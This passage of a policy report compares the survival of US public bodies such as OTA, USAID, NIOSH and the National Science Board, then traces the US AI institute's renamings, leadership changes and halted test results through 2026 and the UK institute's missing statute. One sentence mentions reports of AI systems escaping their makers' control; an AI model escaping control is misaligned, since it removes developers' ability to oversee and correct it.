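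OTA closed because of a change in Congress, its only client. The presidency had not changed hands. The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* quotes Robert Filner, a former Democratic congressman, as saying the office "didn't have much political support".

Because the statute remains, Congress could reopen OTA by funding it and reappointing its two boards. Supporters have tried repeatedly. In 2001 a bill from Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, reused the 1972 act with a new title and some added money, according to Physics Today's *Legislation to revive OTA focuses on science advice to Congress*. In 2007 the appropriations committees funded technology assessments at GAO instead. In 2019 the House approved $6.0 million for OTA, about a sixth of its old budget, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*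 puts at $37 million in 2019 dollars. The final law provided nothing. At a hearing that December, only a few members seemed committed to a full revival, according to Rep. Casten's office (2019).

GAO produced 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019, then opened a larger science office with 49 analysts and plans for 140. This replacement for OTA made reviving it less urgent. OTA could still legally reopen because its statute remained in force, but the statute did not keep the staff together or give anyone a strong reason to pay for new staff.

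The Bureau of Mines was older, larger and more like a national laboratory. Congress established it within the Interior Department in 1910, after explosions killed hundreds of miners. By 1995 it had a budget of roughly $150 million and research centres in several states. That September, House and Senate negotiators agreed to stop funding it, and it closed early in 1996. About two-thirds of its programmes by value ended, and about 1,000 employees lost their jobs.

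Other agencies took over the rest. The US Geological Survey took the mineral statistics, and DOE took a metals laboratory in Albany, Oregon, which later joined the National Energy Technology Laboratory. Mine safety researchers in Pittsburgh and Spokane moved to DOE for a few months and then to the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH).

At the time, a senator from Oregon, where the Albany site was, chaired the Appropriations Committee, and a senator from Washington state, where the Spokane site was, chaired its Interior subcommittee. Their influence may have helped those sites, but there was also a strong case for keeping the mine safety work, and Pittsburgh kept its researchers even though no Pennsylvania senator held either post. Having sites in many states did not save the bureau, because Congress could keep the sites it valued and close the others.

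### Units without a statute

The Obama White House set up the US Digital Service in 2014, after the government's health insurance website failed at launch. Its engineers, about 200 of them by the end of 2024, worked with agencies to repair websites and benefit systems. On 20 January 2025 President Trump renamed it the US DOGE Service by executive order and made it the base for Elon Musk's cost-cutting team.

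The Digital Service was useful to the new administration because it already had a budget, a place in the president's office and working relationships with agencies' computer staff. In February its new managers dismissed about 40 of the original employees, and 21 more resigned together in protest. The unit kept its initials, USDS, but a new mission replaced its earlier one. Its position close to the president had helped it get agencies' cooperation, but also allowed the next president to change its work on his first day.

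The technology group 18F did similar work for the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing. The agency founded 18F in 2014 and charged other agencies for the group's work. Early on 1 March 2025, it told about 90 employees that it was eliminating the group, which it described as non-critical. Fee income did not protect 18F, because its customers were agencies under the same president and the General Services Administration could stop offering the service.

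### Emptying bodies that had statutes

John F. Kennedy created the US Agency for International Development (USAID) by executive order in 1961, and Congress established it in law in 1998. It had more than 10,000 staff, most of them overseas. Donald Trump froze foreign aid on his first day back in office, and within weeks officials had put most of USAID's employees on leave and closed its headquarters. In March 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced that the administration had cancelled 83 per cent of USAID's programmes. The State Department took over what remained on 1 July, although Congress had not passed a law to abolish the agency.

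USAID mainly delivered aid, but it also paid for technical work, including a famine early warning network whose forecasts relief organisations use to plan food deliveries. The network went offline in late January 2025 and only partly returned some months later. Courts did little to slow the agency's dismantling. In March a judge in Maryland found that it probably violated the Constitution, but an appeals court suspended the judge's order later that month. The Supreme Court, however, left in place an order to pay about $2 billion for work aid organisations had already finished.

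NIOSH, which Congress created in 1970 to study dangers at work, lost most of its staff and then recovered many of them. On 1 April 2025 the health department announced it would cut about 870 posts there, including those of the mining researchers in Pittsburgh and Spokane whose work had survived the closure of the Bureau of Mines.

A separate law requires the government to offer coal miners free chest X-rays, which NIOSH provides. A West Virginia miner sued, and in May a judge ordered the department to restore the programme. The cuts also threatened the NIOSH certification that manufacturers need to sell new respirator models. Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican who chairs the Senate subcommittee that funds the department, pressed for the staff to return. The department reinstated about 300 people that spring and withdrew hundreds more layoff notices in January 2026. Some specialists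 had probably found other work by then.

### The National Science Board

The National Science Board has helped govern the National Science Foundation (NSF) since 1950. Its members are part-time experts who serve staggered six-year terms. On 24 April 2026, all 22 sitting members received emails ending their appointments immediately, according to CBS News' *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation*. They had been completing a report on the state of American science.

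The board had already lost some of its influence. Its chair, Victor McCrary, said NSF's leaders had instructions not to share spending plans with the board. Several members attributed the instructions to the White House budget office, according to The California Tech's *All 22 National Science Board Members Removed* (2026).

The White House justified the dismissals with a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, *United States v. Arthrex*, which required that a Senate-confirmed official be able to review the decisions of patent judges, whom the Senate had not confirmed. The White House argued that the board's powers raised the same problem. Julia Phillips, one of the dismissed members, replied that the board knew about the ruling and had been careful to present its positions as recommendations (Taylor, 2026, *Administration Explains National Science Board Firing as Criticism Grows*). The patent judges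 kept their jobs, so the case offered a milder remedy than dismissal even if the White House was right about the board's powers.

National Science Board members needed Senate confirmation until the Presidential Appointment Efficiency and Streamlining Act of 2011, which became law in 2012. Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, argues that this change opened the way to the dismissals. The White House did cite the change as its reason. But confirmation affects appointments more than removals, and the House Science Committee Democrats' *Letter to President Trump on NSB Firings* (2026) concedes that the board's statute set no conditions for removal. A confirmation requirement would have made it harder to fill the seats with loyal replacements.

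The seats were still empty in September. NSF had also lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025 and had no confirmed director. Its acting director plans to leave at the end of 2026 (Zhang's *NSF Acting Director, Chief of Staff to Exit* (2026)). In November a Senate committee postponed its vote on the president's nominee, Jim O'Neill, because its Republican chairman doubted that O'Neill had done enough to defend science (SEJ's *Senate Panel Vote On National Science Foundation Nominee Is Abruptly Pulled* (2026)).

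Congress had meanwhile rejected a proposed 57 per cent cut to NSF's budget and provided $8.75 billion for FY2026, but NSF still lost staff and its board remained unfilled.

Taylor cites a *Nature* analysis that found the administration had dissolved or merged more than 100 scientific advisory committees. Riddle (2026), in *Trump cuts to science advisory boards have long-lasting consequences, researchers say*, puts the number of dismissed experts in the hundreds.

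### Court rulings on layoffs

In February 2025 Trump ordered agencies to prepare for large reductions in force. In May a judge in San Francisco halted the plans at about twenty departments and agencies, reasoning that a president needs Congress's agreement to reorganise the government on that scale. The Supreme Court lifted the judge's order on 8 July, saying that the president's instruction was probably lawful but taking no position on any agency's plan. Six days later, without explanation, it allowed the Education Department to dismiss nearly 1,400 people.

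Both were emergency orders, which settle only what may happen while a case continues. For a body that depends on specialists, the difference between an emergency order and a final judgment may not matter much, because the specialists are unlikely to wait several years for the judgment.

Congress has more power over layoffs than these orders suggest. The law that ended the long government shutdown in November 2025 cancelled the layoffs made during it and barred new ones until 30 January 2026. Congress won these terms because the president needed a funding law, which gave it leverage that no individual agency has.

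### Court rulings on removing board members

A 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, allowed Congress to protect members of some commissions from dismissal except for reasons such as neglect of duty. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove protected officials while their lawsuits continued (Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*). The Court overruled the precedent by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

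The case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, that officials who use this power act for the president, and that the president must therefore be free to remove them. It held that the commission exercises executive power because it writes binding rules and takes companies to court, so its members cannot be protected from dismissal. On the same day, the court upheld such protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of the bank's distinct history.

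The reasoning may not apply to every technical body. The majority left open a possible exception for agencies that exercise no executive power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority described executive power partly as carrying out Congress's instructions against private parties. A board that only measured things and published the results might not fit that description, but no court has decided such a case. The National Science Board would be a poor test case because it also approves spending and its members had no statutory protection against removal.

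The court also did not decide whether a president can directly remove lower officials whom a department head appoints. The Congressional Research Service warns that the ruling may affect the job protection of ordinary civil servants.

Lewis found that agencies whose leaders had fixed terms tended to last longer, but the finding covers 1946 to 1997, when presidents generally had to respect protections against removal that are now void or in doubt. Congress can still require a quorum before a commission acts. That could restrain a regulator whose board a president had emptied, but it would stop a testing institute from working.

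### The law on withheld money

On 25 September 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended, Trump proposed cancelling about $810 million in 11 accounts, mainly for immigrant services and diversity programmes. Such late proposals, which let the money lapse, are called pocket rescissions. GAO rejected the manoeuvre on 29 September in a decision titled *Impoundment Control Act of 1974*. Its lawyers wrote that withholding money past its expiry undermines Congress's control of spending, whatever the amount (Freking, 2026, *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*).

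States, housing groups and education grant recipients sued. In the housing case a judge paused the deadline for $56 million of grants, according to Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump's funding clawback* (2026). Congress had authorised and funded the education programmes, but their supporters complained that the administration was trying to shut them down.

A similar proposal in 2025 covered $4.9 billion of foreign aid. A lower court blocked it, but the Supreme Court let it go ahead while the case continued. Freking reports that the president's authority over foreign affairs was a major factor in that decision, so the outcome may differ for domestic programmes. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*, which is strongly critical of the administration, notes that the court was also provisionally open to the argument that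 private groups cannot sue under the 1974 act. If courts accept that argument, enforcement would fall mainly to the head of GAO, who has rarely sued over withheld money. By early October 2026 no court had ruled that pocket rescissions are lawful.

Appeals courts gave mixed answers on cancelled grants in August 2026:

- The full appeals court in Washington kept an order protecting $20 billion of climate grants, reversing three of its own judges (Law360's *DC Circ. Leaves EPA Grant Injunction Intact*).
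- Another ruling blocked a mass freeze on grants but held that agencies could not be forced to pay them out (Guillén (2026), in *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*).
- A divided court suspended an order to revive a $2.8 billion programme at the Environmental Protection Agency (Clark (2026), in *Appeals court sides with EPA on climate grant pause*).

A recipient can therefore win the argument about legality and still not get the money. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026) adds that much of the law on federal spending is exempt from court review.

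DOE's laboratories are less exposed to pocket rescissions than most bodies. Congress normally gives the Office of Science money that does not expire, so a rescission proposed late in the fiscal year cannot make it lapse, though officials can still delay spending it.

### Comparison with the laboratories

The table lists the seven bodies in the order in which they closed or lost their people.

| Body | Legal basis | Approximate size beforehand | Who acted | What remained |
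|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | Statute, 1972 | 100–200 staff | Congress, 1995 | The statute; GAO later did some similar work |
| Bureau of Mines | Statute, 1910 | $150 million a year | Congress, 1995–1996 | About a third of the programmes, in other agencies |
| US Digital Service | Executive decision, 2014 | 200 staff | President, January 2025 | Budget and position, for a new purpose |
| USAID | Executive order, 1961; statute, 1998 | Over 10,000 staff | President and State Department, 2025 | Some programmes, in the State Department |
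| 18F | Executive decision, 2014 | 90 staff | Parent agency, March 2025 | Very little |
| NIOSH | Statute, 1970 | Over 1,000 staff | Health department, April 2025 | The institute, with many staff reinstated |
| National Science Board | Statute, 1950 | 22 part-time members | President, April 2026 | The statute and empty seats |

Five of the seven bodies in the table had statutes, as the laboratories' parent department does, so a statute does not guarantee survival. The table includes only bodies that failed, so it cannot show whether statutes reduce the risk of failure. Studies that followed both survivors and failures are better evidence, and most of the American ones found that agencies created by law lasted longer.

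The wording of a statute also seems to matter. The X-ray programme had a duty specific enough for a miner to enforce, whereas USAID's statute established the agency but did not stop the administration from removing its staff. Widder reports that the FY2027 request would close NSF's social science directorate, which has no statute, and cut its technology directorate, which Congress created by law, by 43 per cent. The administration may also treat the two directorates differently because it dislikes social science more.

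Size does not predict survival. The seven bodies in this section ranged from a part-time board to an agency with more staff than most national laboratories, while Ames National Laboratory has lasted since the 1940s with about 300 employees.

Geography is a somewhat better explanation. OTA and the Digital Service had few employees outside Washington, and most USAID employees worked abroad, so few members of Congress stood to lose many local jobs. The Bureau of Mines is the exception, though some of its sites stayed open after it closed.

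Survival matches most closely with having clients who would notice a loss quickly and could act on it. Miners, respirator manufacturers and a well-placed senator all wanted NIOSH's work to continue. The military needs the weapons laboratories, and thousands of university scientists use the civilian laboratories' machines. USAID's beneficiaries could not vote in American elections, and 18F's customers could not openly defy the president. However, it is easy to read this pattern into the cases in hindsight, because any body that recovers will turn out to have had supporters.

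Nearly all the laboratories also rely on contractors' employees, whereas the executive could directly dismiss most of the people who worked for the seven bodies. This difference may help to explain what happened in 2025, but it does not explain the closures of the 1990s, when Congress ended the funding for OTA and the Bureau of Mines. A contractor would have lost that funding too. The National Energy Technology Laboratory survived both periods even though its staff are federal employees.

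The cases are too few to separate these explanations. Just five yes-or-no features (whether a body had a statute, a large staff, sites in several states, powerful clients and federal employees) make 32 possible combinations. The seven failures cover at most seven of them, and the 17 laboratories add only a few more because they are so similar. Most of the comparisons needed to isolate one feature, such as between two bodies that differ only in whether their staff are federal employees, are therefore impossible.

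The seven cases are also not independent. Five of them come from the first sixteen months of one presidency, when the same few officials were making decisions across the government. Some of these five cases may not be over, since a later president could appoint a new National Science Board under the existing law, and NIOSH got many of its staff back within a year.

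## The US AI institute from 2023 to 2026

The US AI institute has no statute of its own and a federal workforce, so it has more in common with the bodies that lost their staff in 2025 than with most of the national laboratories. It has still survived a change of president, two changes of name and a series of leaders who served only briefly. Official announcements and executive orders give firm dates for most of these events. The reasons why leaders left and test results stopped appearing are less well documented in these sources, and much of what is known about them comes from journalists who quote unnamed officials.

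### Founding under Biden

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023, according to a note in the U.S. Code. His administration announced the institute at Britain's AI Safety Summit, which opened two days later (Meyer 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*). The Commerce Department created the institute inside NIST at Biden's direction, without an act of Congress.

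The institute needed other organisations' cooperation from the start. NIST announced a supporting consortium on 2 November 2023 and says more than 280 organisations took part. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta joined, but Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla did not. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed formal agreements with the institute. The institute and its British counterpart also jointly evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An online wiki, EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, puts the US institute's initial budget at $10 million.

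National security was part of the institute's work before Trump returned to office. Before it was renamed, the institute formed a taskforce with specialists from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce continued after the renaming, and by May 2026, according to NIST, it included people from more than ten agencies.

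### The change of president

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute stayed open because it rested on a Commerce Department decision, which the revocation did not cancel. Three days later Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which required officials to review agency actions taken under Biden's order and undo any that conflicted with the new policy. In December he described Biden's policy as an attempt to "paralyze this industry" in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (The White House, 2025).

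Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, announced in early February 2025 that she was leaving. NIST's director had stepped down at the start of the year. On 19 February two news organisations reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, mostly people on probation. Most of the institute's staff were still on probation because it was little more than a year old. The dismissals could therefore have emptied the institute without singling it out, even if they hardly touched older parts of NIST. Meyer wrote that the institute seemed "effectively done for".

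That prediction was wrong. NIST did lose 15 per cent of its staff in about a year, but the institute was still operating in June. Howard Lutnick, who became commerce secretary that February, had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing and said he wanted other countries to adopt American standards. His support may have helped, but his remarks at the hearing aren't evidence that he intervened to protect the institute.

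### A new name and a different mission

In June 2025 Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Slides from NIST (2025) show that it would stay within the agency and keep working with its other AI programmes. The table compares the institute's earlier goals, mainly from its May 2024 strategic plan, with the duties the department announced in 2025. SSTI, an organisation that follows science policy, reproduced those duties.

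| Subject | Under the first name | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall purpose | Advance the science and practice of AI safety | Be industry's main government contact for testing and research on commercial AI |
| Guidelines | Develop guidelines for safe AI | Develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards |
| Testing | Evaluate advanced models under voluntary agreements | Evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological weapons |
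| Foreign systems | Not one of the plan's three main goals | Compare American and foreign systems and look for hidden weaknesses in the foreign ones |
| Work abroad | Cooperate with other countries' safety institutes | Oppose foreign rules that would burden American companies |

The testing duty changed least. The institute still relied on voluntary agreements and studied dangerous capabilities, as its taskforce had under Biden. But the phrase "demonstrable risks" gave it less reason to study dangers that nobody has yet observed, and the changes in the last two rows made it partly a tool for competing with other countries. In this partial re-scoping, the institute kept much of its technical work but had to justify it differently.

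Lutnick's stated reason was that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The institute had no power to limit anyone, so his complaint makes more sense if it was about influence. Customers and state legislators may come to expect companies to follow voluntary guidelines.

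The institute soon began publishing work that matched its new duties. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and reported shortcomings and security risks. It published a second evaluation, of DeepSeek's V4 Pro model, on 1 May 2026. Both evaluations covered foreign systems, so they are weak evidence of whether the institute was free to publish results that embarrassed an American company.

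### Two directors in four months

Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the institute for FY2026. This maximum was no higher than the institute's reported first budget, although the models it tests had become far more capable and prices had risen.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the institute, then replaced him within days. Accounts differ on whether he had held the job. According to ABC News, the department hired him and then fired him. Mitchell's sources said he was still completing the paperwork when the department selected someone else. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

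The official gave no reason for the change. Mitchell notes that Burns had most recently worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defense secretary had declared the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute is a plausible explanation for Burns's removal, but the timing is the main evidence for it. The department must have known he had worked at Anthropic when it chose him, so if that was the problem, someone probably objected afterward.

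His replacement was Chris Fall, who had managed a much larger organisation, DOE's Office of Science, during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary. In April, however, the department had announced Fall as the institute's "next Director" and praised the scientific leadership he would bring. The statement Mitchell quotes does not mention a short term. Both accounts could be true if the department had privately agreed a short term with him.

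Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on 30 June, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, and the Commerce official said that Raman was already reviewing candidates. In early November there was still no permanent director. An acting head who also runs NIST has limited time for a small unit, and may be reluctant to make long-term commitments that would bind a successor.

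### New partners in the spring of 2026

The institute continued to attract partners despite the trouble over its leadership. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release and carry out other research. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* dates the announcement to 5 May. The institute thus gained the cooperation of xAI, which had stayed out of the consortium under Biden. The new mission may have made cooperation easier for Musk, or xAI may have wanted the same access to government testers as its competitors.

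The institute also took on work outside national security. In March it signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit whose software lets evaluators work with private data without taking possession of it. The two planned to study, among other things, how much AI raises workers' productivity, according to NIST. The institute also agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, to help assess AI systems that agencies were considering buying (NIST). Federal buyers are among the users of its tests who could become the institute's allies.

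On 29 May NIST removed the word "safety" from the consortium's name as well, making it the NIST AI Consortium. NIST said the new name reflected broader goals, including innovation and adoption, and that the change would help carry out Trump's AI action plan, according to The National (2026). ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reports that the consortium would also support the use of AI in science and promote American technology. Its six task groups still included one on labelling AI risks and one on measurement methods.

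Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the wider scope, according to MeriTalk. NIST could so change the consortium's purpose while keeping the membership it had built since 2023. Organisations that had joined mainly to work on safety had to accept the new terms or leave.

### The order of 2 June and the missing results

By summer the administration wanted the government to test advanced AI more. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026). It opens by crediting his administration with removing constraints on developers, but its practical concern is that AI could help people attack computer systems. Trump asked developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. In earlier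 drafts the period was 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

Trump gave much of the new work to agencies outside the Commerce Department. He directed the treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to create a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. They would also decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The order gave these agencies a central role in testing cyber capabilities, one of the US AI institute's main subjects, though it did not formally take away the institute's job of leading unclassified evaluations.

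A week later, on 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting the institute over growing national security concerns. Officials had reportedly told the institute to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. Keeping some of these findings secret can be justified, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help an attacker repeat it. That argument is weaker for summaries that leave out the methods, and it does not apply to every kind of result.

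Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter of 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He asked the White House to let the institute keep publishing "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's role and wanted the two bodies to work together. He argued that open findings help American researchers and developers, and that the DeepSeek evaluations had warned businesses about unsafe Chinese models. He appealed to the administration's own priorities and did not accuse anyone of hiding bad news about American companies.

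Budd addressed the letter to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. He sent Lutnick only a copy, although the institute belongs to Lutnick's department. Reuters later relayed a report that Lutnick had invited both men to manage the institute jointly with the department in about April, when Fall replaced Burns. Budd may have written to them because he knew who was making the decisions, or because they were responsible for carrying out the June order.

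The halt may not have covered every model. The institute's page lists a result for GLM-5.2, the Chinese model released in June. Unless the institute tested it within days of its release, it did so after the reported instruction. An exemption for Chinese systems would be consistent with the institute's duty to assess foreign models and with Budd's argument, but no official has publicly confirmed one.

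As of early December 2026, the institute had not resumed its reports on named systems, the latest of which covered GLM-5.2. On 24 November it did publish its draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The draft could help other testers produce more reliable results, but a hospital or bank could not use it to learn whether a particular model is safe to buy. Its publication shows that the institute can still complete and release technical work.

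### "Super intelligence"

The institute's third name came from Trump's objection to the word "artificial", which he told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 made the technology sound fake. He then asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" won about 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes. On 29 September he signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026) gives its number as Executive Order 14434.

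Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. Existing regulations and contracts could keep the old words. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that the order uses the definition of AI already in federal law, so the new term covers the same systems. Kratsios had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition for Congress to consider.

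Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses people at nearly everything. Federal documents now also use the term for ordinary commercial software. A foreign government or company could therefore conclude from the institute's new title that the institute tests only hypothetical future systems.

By the following afternoon, NIST had retitled its main AI page *Super intelligence*. The institute was using its third name, CAISSI, by 12 October at the latest. Its first two listed duties are almost the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The new list also refers to "NIST staff" where the old one named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory (NIST).

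Lutnick chose the 2025 name to show that the institute had a new purpose, and he changed its duties at the same time. The institute had to change its name again in 2026 to comply with a rule that applied to the whole executive branch. Outsiders still had to learn a new name, but the second renaming is poor evidence that anyone wanted to weaken the institute.

On the day he signed the order, Trump also met the leaders of several technology companies. Six of them, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed a voluntary accord with no legal force. According to Mills, they promised internal controls, independent assessments of those controls and oversight by their boards. The institute would be an obvious candidate to check compliance, but as of November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

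### Two readings of the White House's role

The three senior officials reportedly moving to the White House would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Reuters relayed on 12 October. A White House official cited problems coordinating with the Commerce Department and said the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions about AI. This report and ABC News's account of informal reporting lines both indicate that control was moving towards the White House, but neither establishes who now approves the institute's work.

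This could be read as political interference. Critics feared deference to the technology industry, and told ABC News that the White House could also politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped that "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" would carry out such policy. The missing results support the concern about politicisation. So does the informality of the arrangement, because Congress and the public cannot easily find out who blocked a report if reporting lines are not written down.

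The other reading is that the institute needed powerful allies who could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. It had a small budget and no permanent director, and the June order had given an important part of AI testing to larger agencies. Reuters reports that the institute still has a role in the administration's system for testing advanced models before release, and Kratsios and Cairncross are better placed than a junior Commerce official to defend that role. Larger agencies might also be more willing to share information with staff who work for the president's advisers.

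Both readings could be correct, since officials can give an institute more influence over private decisions while letting it tell the public less. So far the evidence for interference is somewhat stronger, because published results have stopped and no extra money has appeared. This is still weak evidence of a motive, since the White House might be protecting dangerous information, sparing companies embarrassment or taking a long time to review reports.

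Some future events could help show which reading is right. A larger request for the institute in the next president's budget would support the idea that closer ties bring resources. Publishing an unfavourable result about an American model would weaken the charge that the White House is protecting the industry. Moving the three officials to the White House without replacing them would be a bad sign under either reading, because the institute would lose their expertise.

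The arrangement could also slow publication even if nobody intends to suppress anything. Lutnick, Kratsios, Cairncross and Raman all have some authority over the institute or its staff. If each could stop a report, and each independently approved it with a probability of 0.8 (an invented figure), only about 41 per cent of reports (0.8⁴) would appear. Each report, like an annual appropriation, needs a new agreement.

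In October Trump created what he called a Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. He also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy across the government. The institute then had to satisfy another senior official, whose main job involves protecting classified information.

### The six parts at three dates

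The table shows the results of the six-part test for the last full day of Biden's term, the day before the June order, and the start of December 2026.

| Part | 19 January 2025 | 1 June 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Kept | Kept, within NIST | Kept, within NIST |
| Name | Original | Changed once | Changed twice |
| Mission | Original | Partly changed, towards security and competition | Much the same on paper; other agencies also measure cyber capabilities |
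| Money | About $10 million a year | Up to $10 million | $10 million a year |
| Staff | Director in post; most staff recently hired | Director in post after the April reversal | Acting director only; further departures, and three senior officials reportedly moving |
| Freedom to publish | Results published, including a joint test with Britain | Results published, though the recent ones concern Chinese models | Guidance published; no results on named systems under the current name |

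The rows for existence and money changed least, and judged by those alone, the institute would appear almost unharmed. The staff row is the least certain, because NIST's overall staff losses do not show how many people left the institute or whether they were the ones who knew how to run its tests.

The handover in January 2025 explains only part of the damage. Within five months, the institute had lost its director, its original name and part of its mission, but it kept publishing for at least another eleven months. Most of the trouble over leadership and publication came in 2026, under the same president and commerce secretary. The studies of agency lifetimes that measure turnover by the party in the White House would record no change in that period. The British finding that new ministers endanger their predecessors' agencies also fits poorly, because Lutnick had already renamed the institute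 to suit himself.

A better explanation may be that the institute's subject became more important. In early 2025 few senior officials had much reason to fight over a small testing unit. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic had restricted its Mythos Preview model to about 40 organisations because of its hacking abilities, and that summer there were reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. More parts of the government then wanted a say in testing. The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it. Congress has not passed a pending bill to codify the institute, so executive branch officials can still rearrange it among themselves.

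## The UK AI institute under three prime ministers

Like its US counterpart, the UK AI institute has no statutory basis, and in 2026 control of it also moved closer to the head of government. It has still kept its funding and most of its research through one change of governing party and two changes of prime minister. Ministers' statements and budget documents are good evidence of what the government decided and when, but weaker evidence of how well the institute works, because ministers have reason to praise it and most figures on its staff and testing come from the government.

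### A Conservative creation

In 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government committed £100 million to a taskforce on advanced AI models, which began work that April in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), a department Sunak had just created. On 2 November, at the end of Britain's AI Safety Summit, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute and told it to test new types of AI. By then, officials had spent four months building its first team. *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government's announcement, described the change as putting the taskforce "on a permanent footing".

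The ministerial foreword to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) compared the release of ChatGPT to the launch of Sputnik because progress in AI had taken people by surprise. Ministers presented the paper to Parliament but did not ask it to pass an Act. The institute's permanent footing was therefore only a promise, which the next government was free to drop.

### Labour's promise of a statute

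Labour won the July 2024 election, and Keir Starmer became prime minister. Within weeks, his government promised more than Sunak had. In the King's Speech of 17 July, which set out its planned laws, the government said it intended to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. Ministers told Parliament that the same legislation would establish the institute in law and give it "a permanent remit".

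Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference in November that the law would come within a year. It would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, according to a report reposted in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*. In December he assured lawmakers that the binding rules would be no stricter than the voluntary ones, as Hersey (2024) reported in *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*. The government also promised the law in its reply to a Commons committee, saying the aim was to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, according to the summary in SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

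By the following summer ministers had stopped repeating the promise. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. The junior minister, Clark, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and made no commitment (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). In October a member of the Lords asked about binding regulatory functions, and Lloyd gave much the same answer (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026).

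Some Labour members were dissatisfied. Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that month that pre-release testing had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

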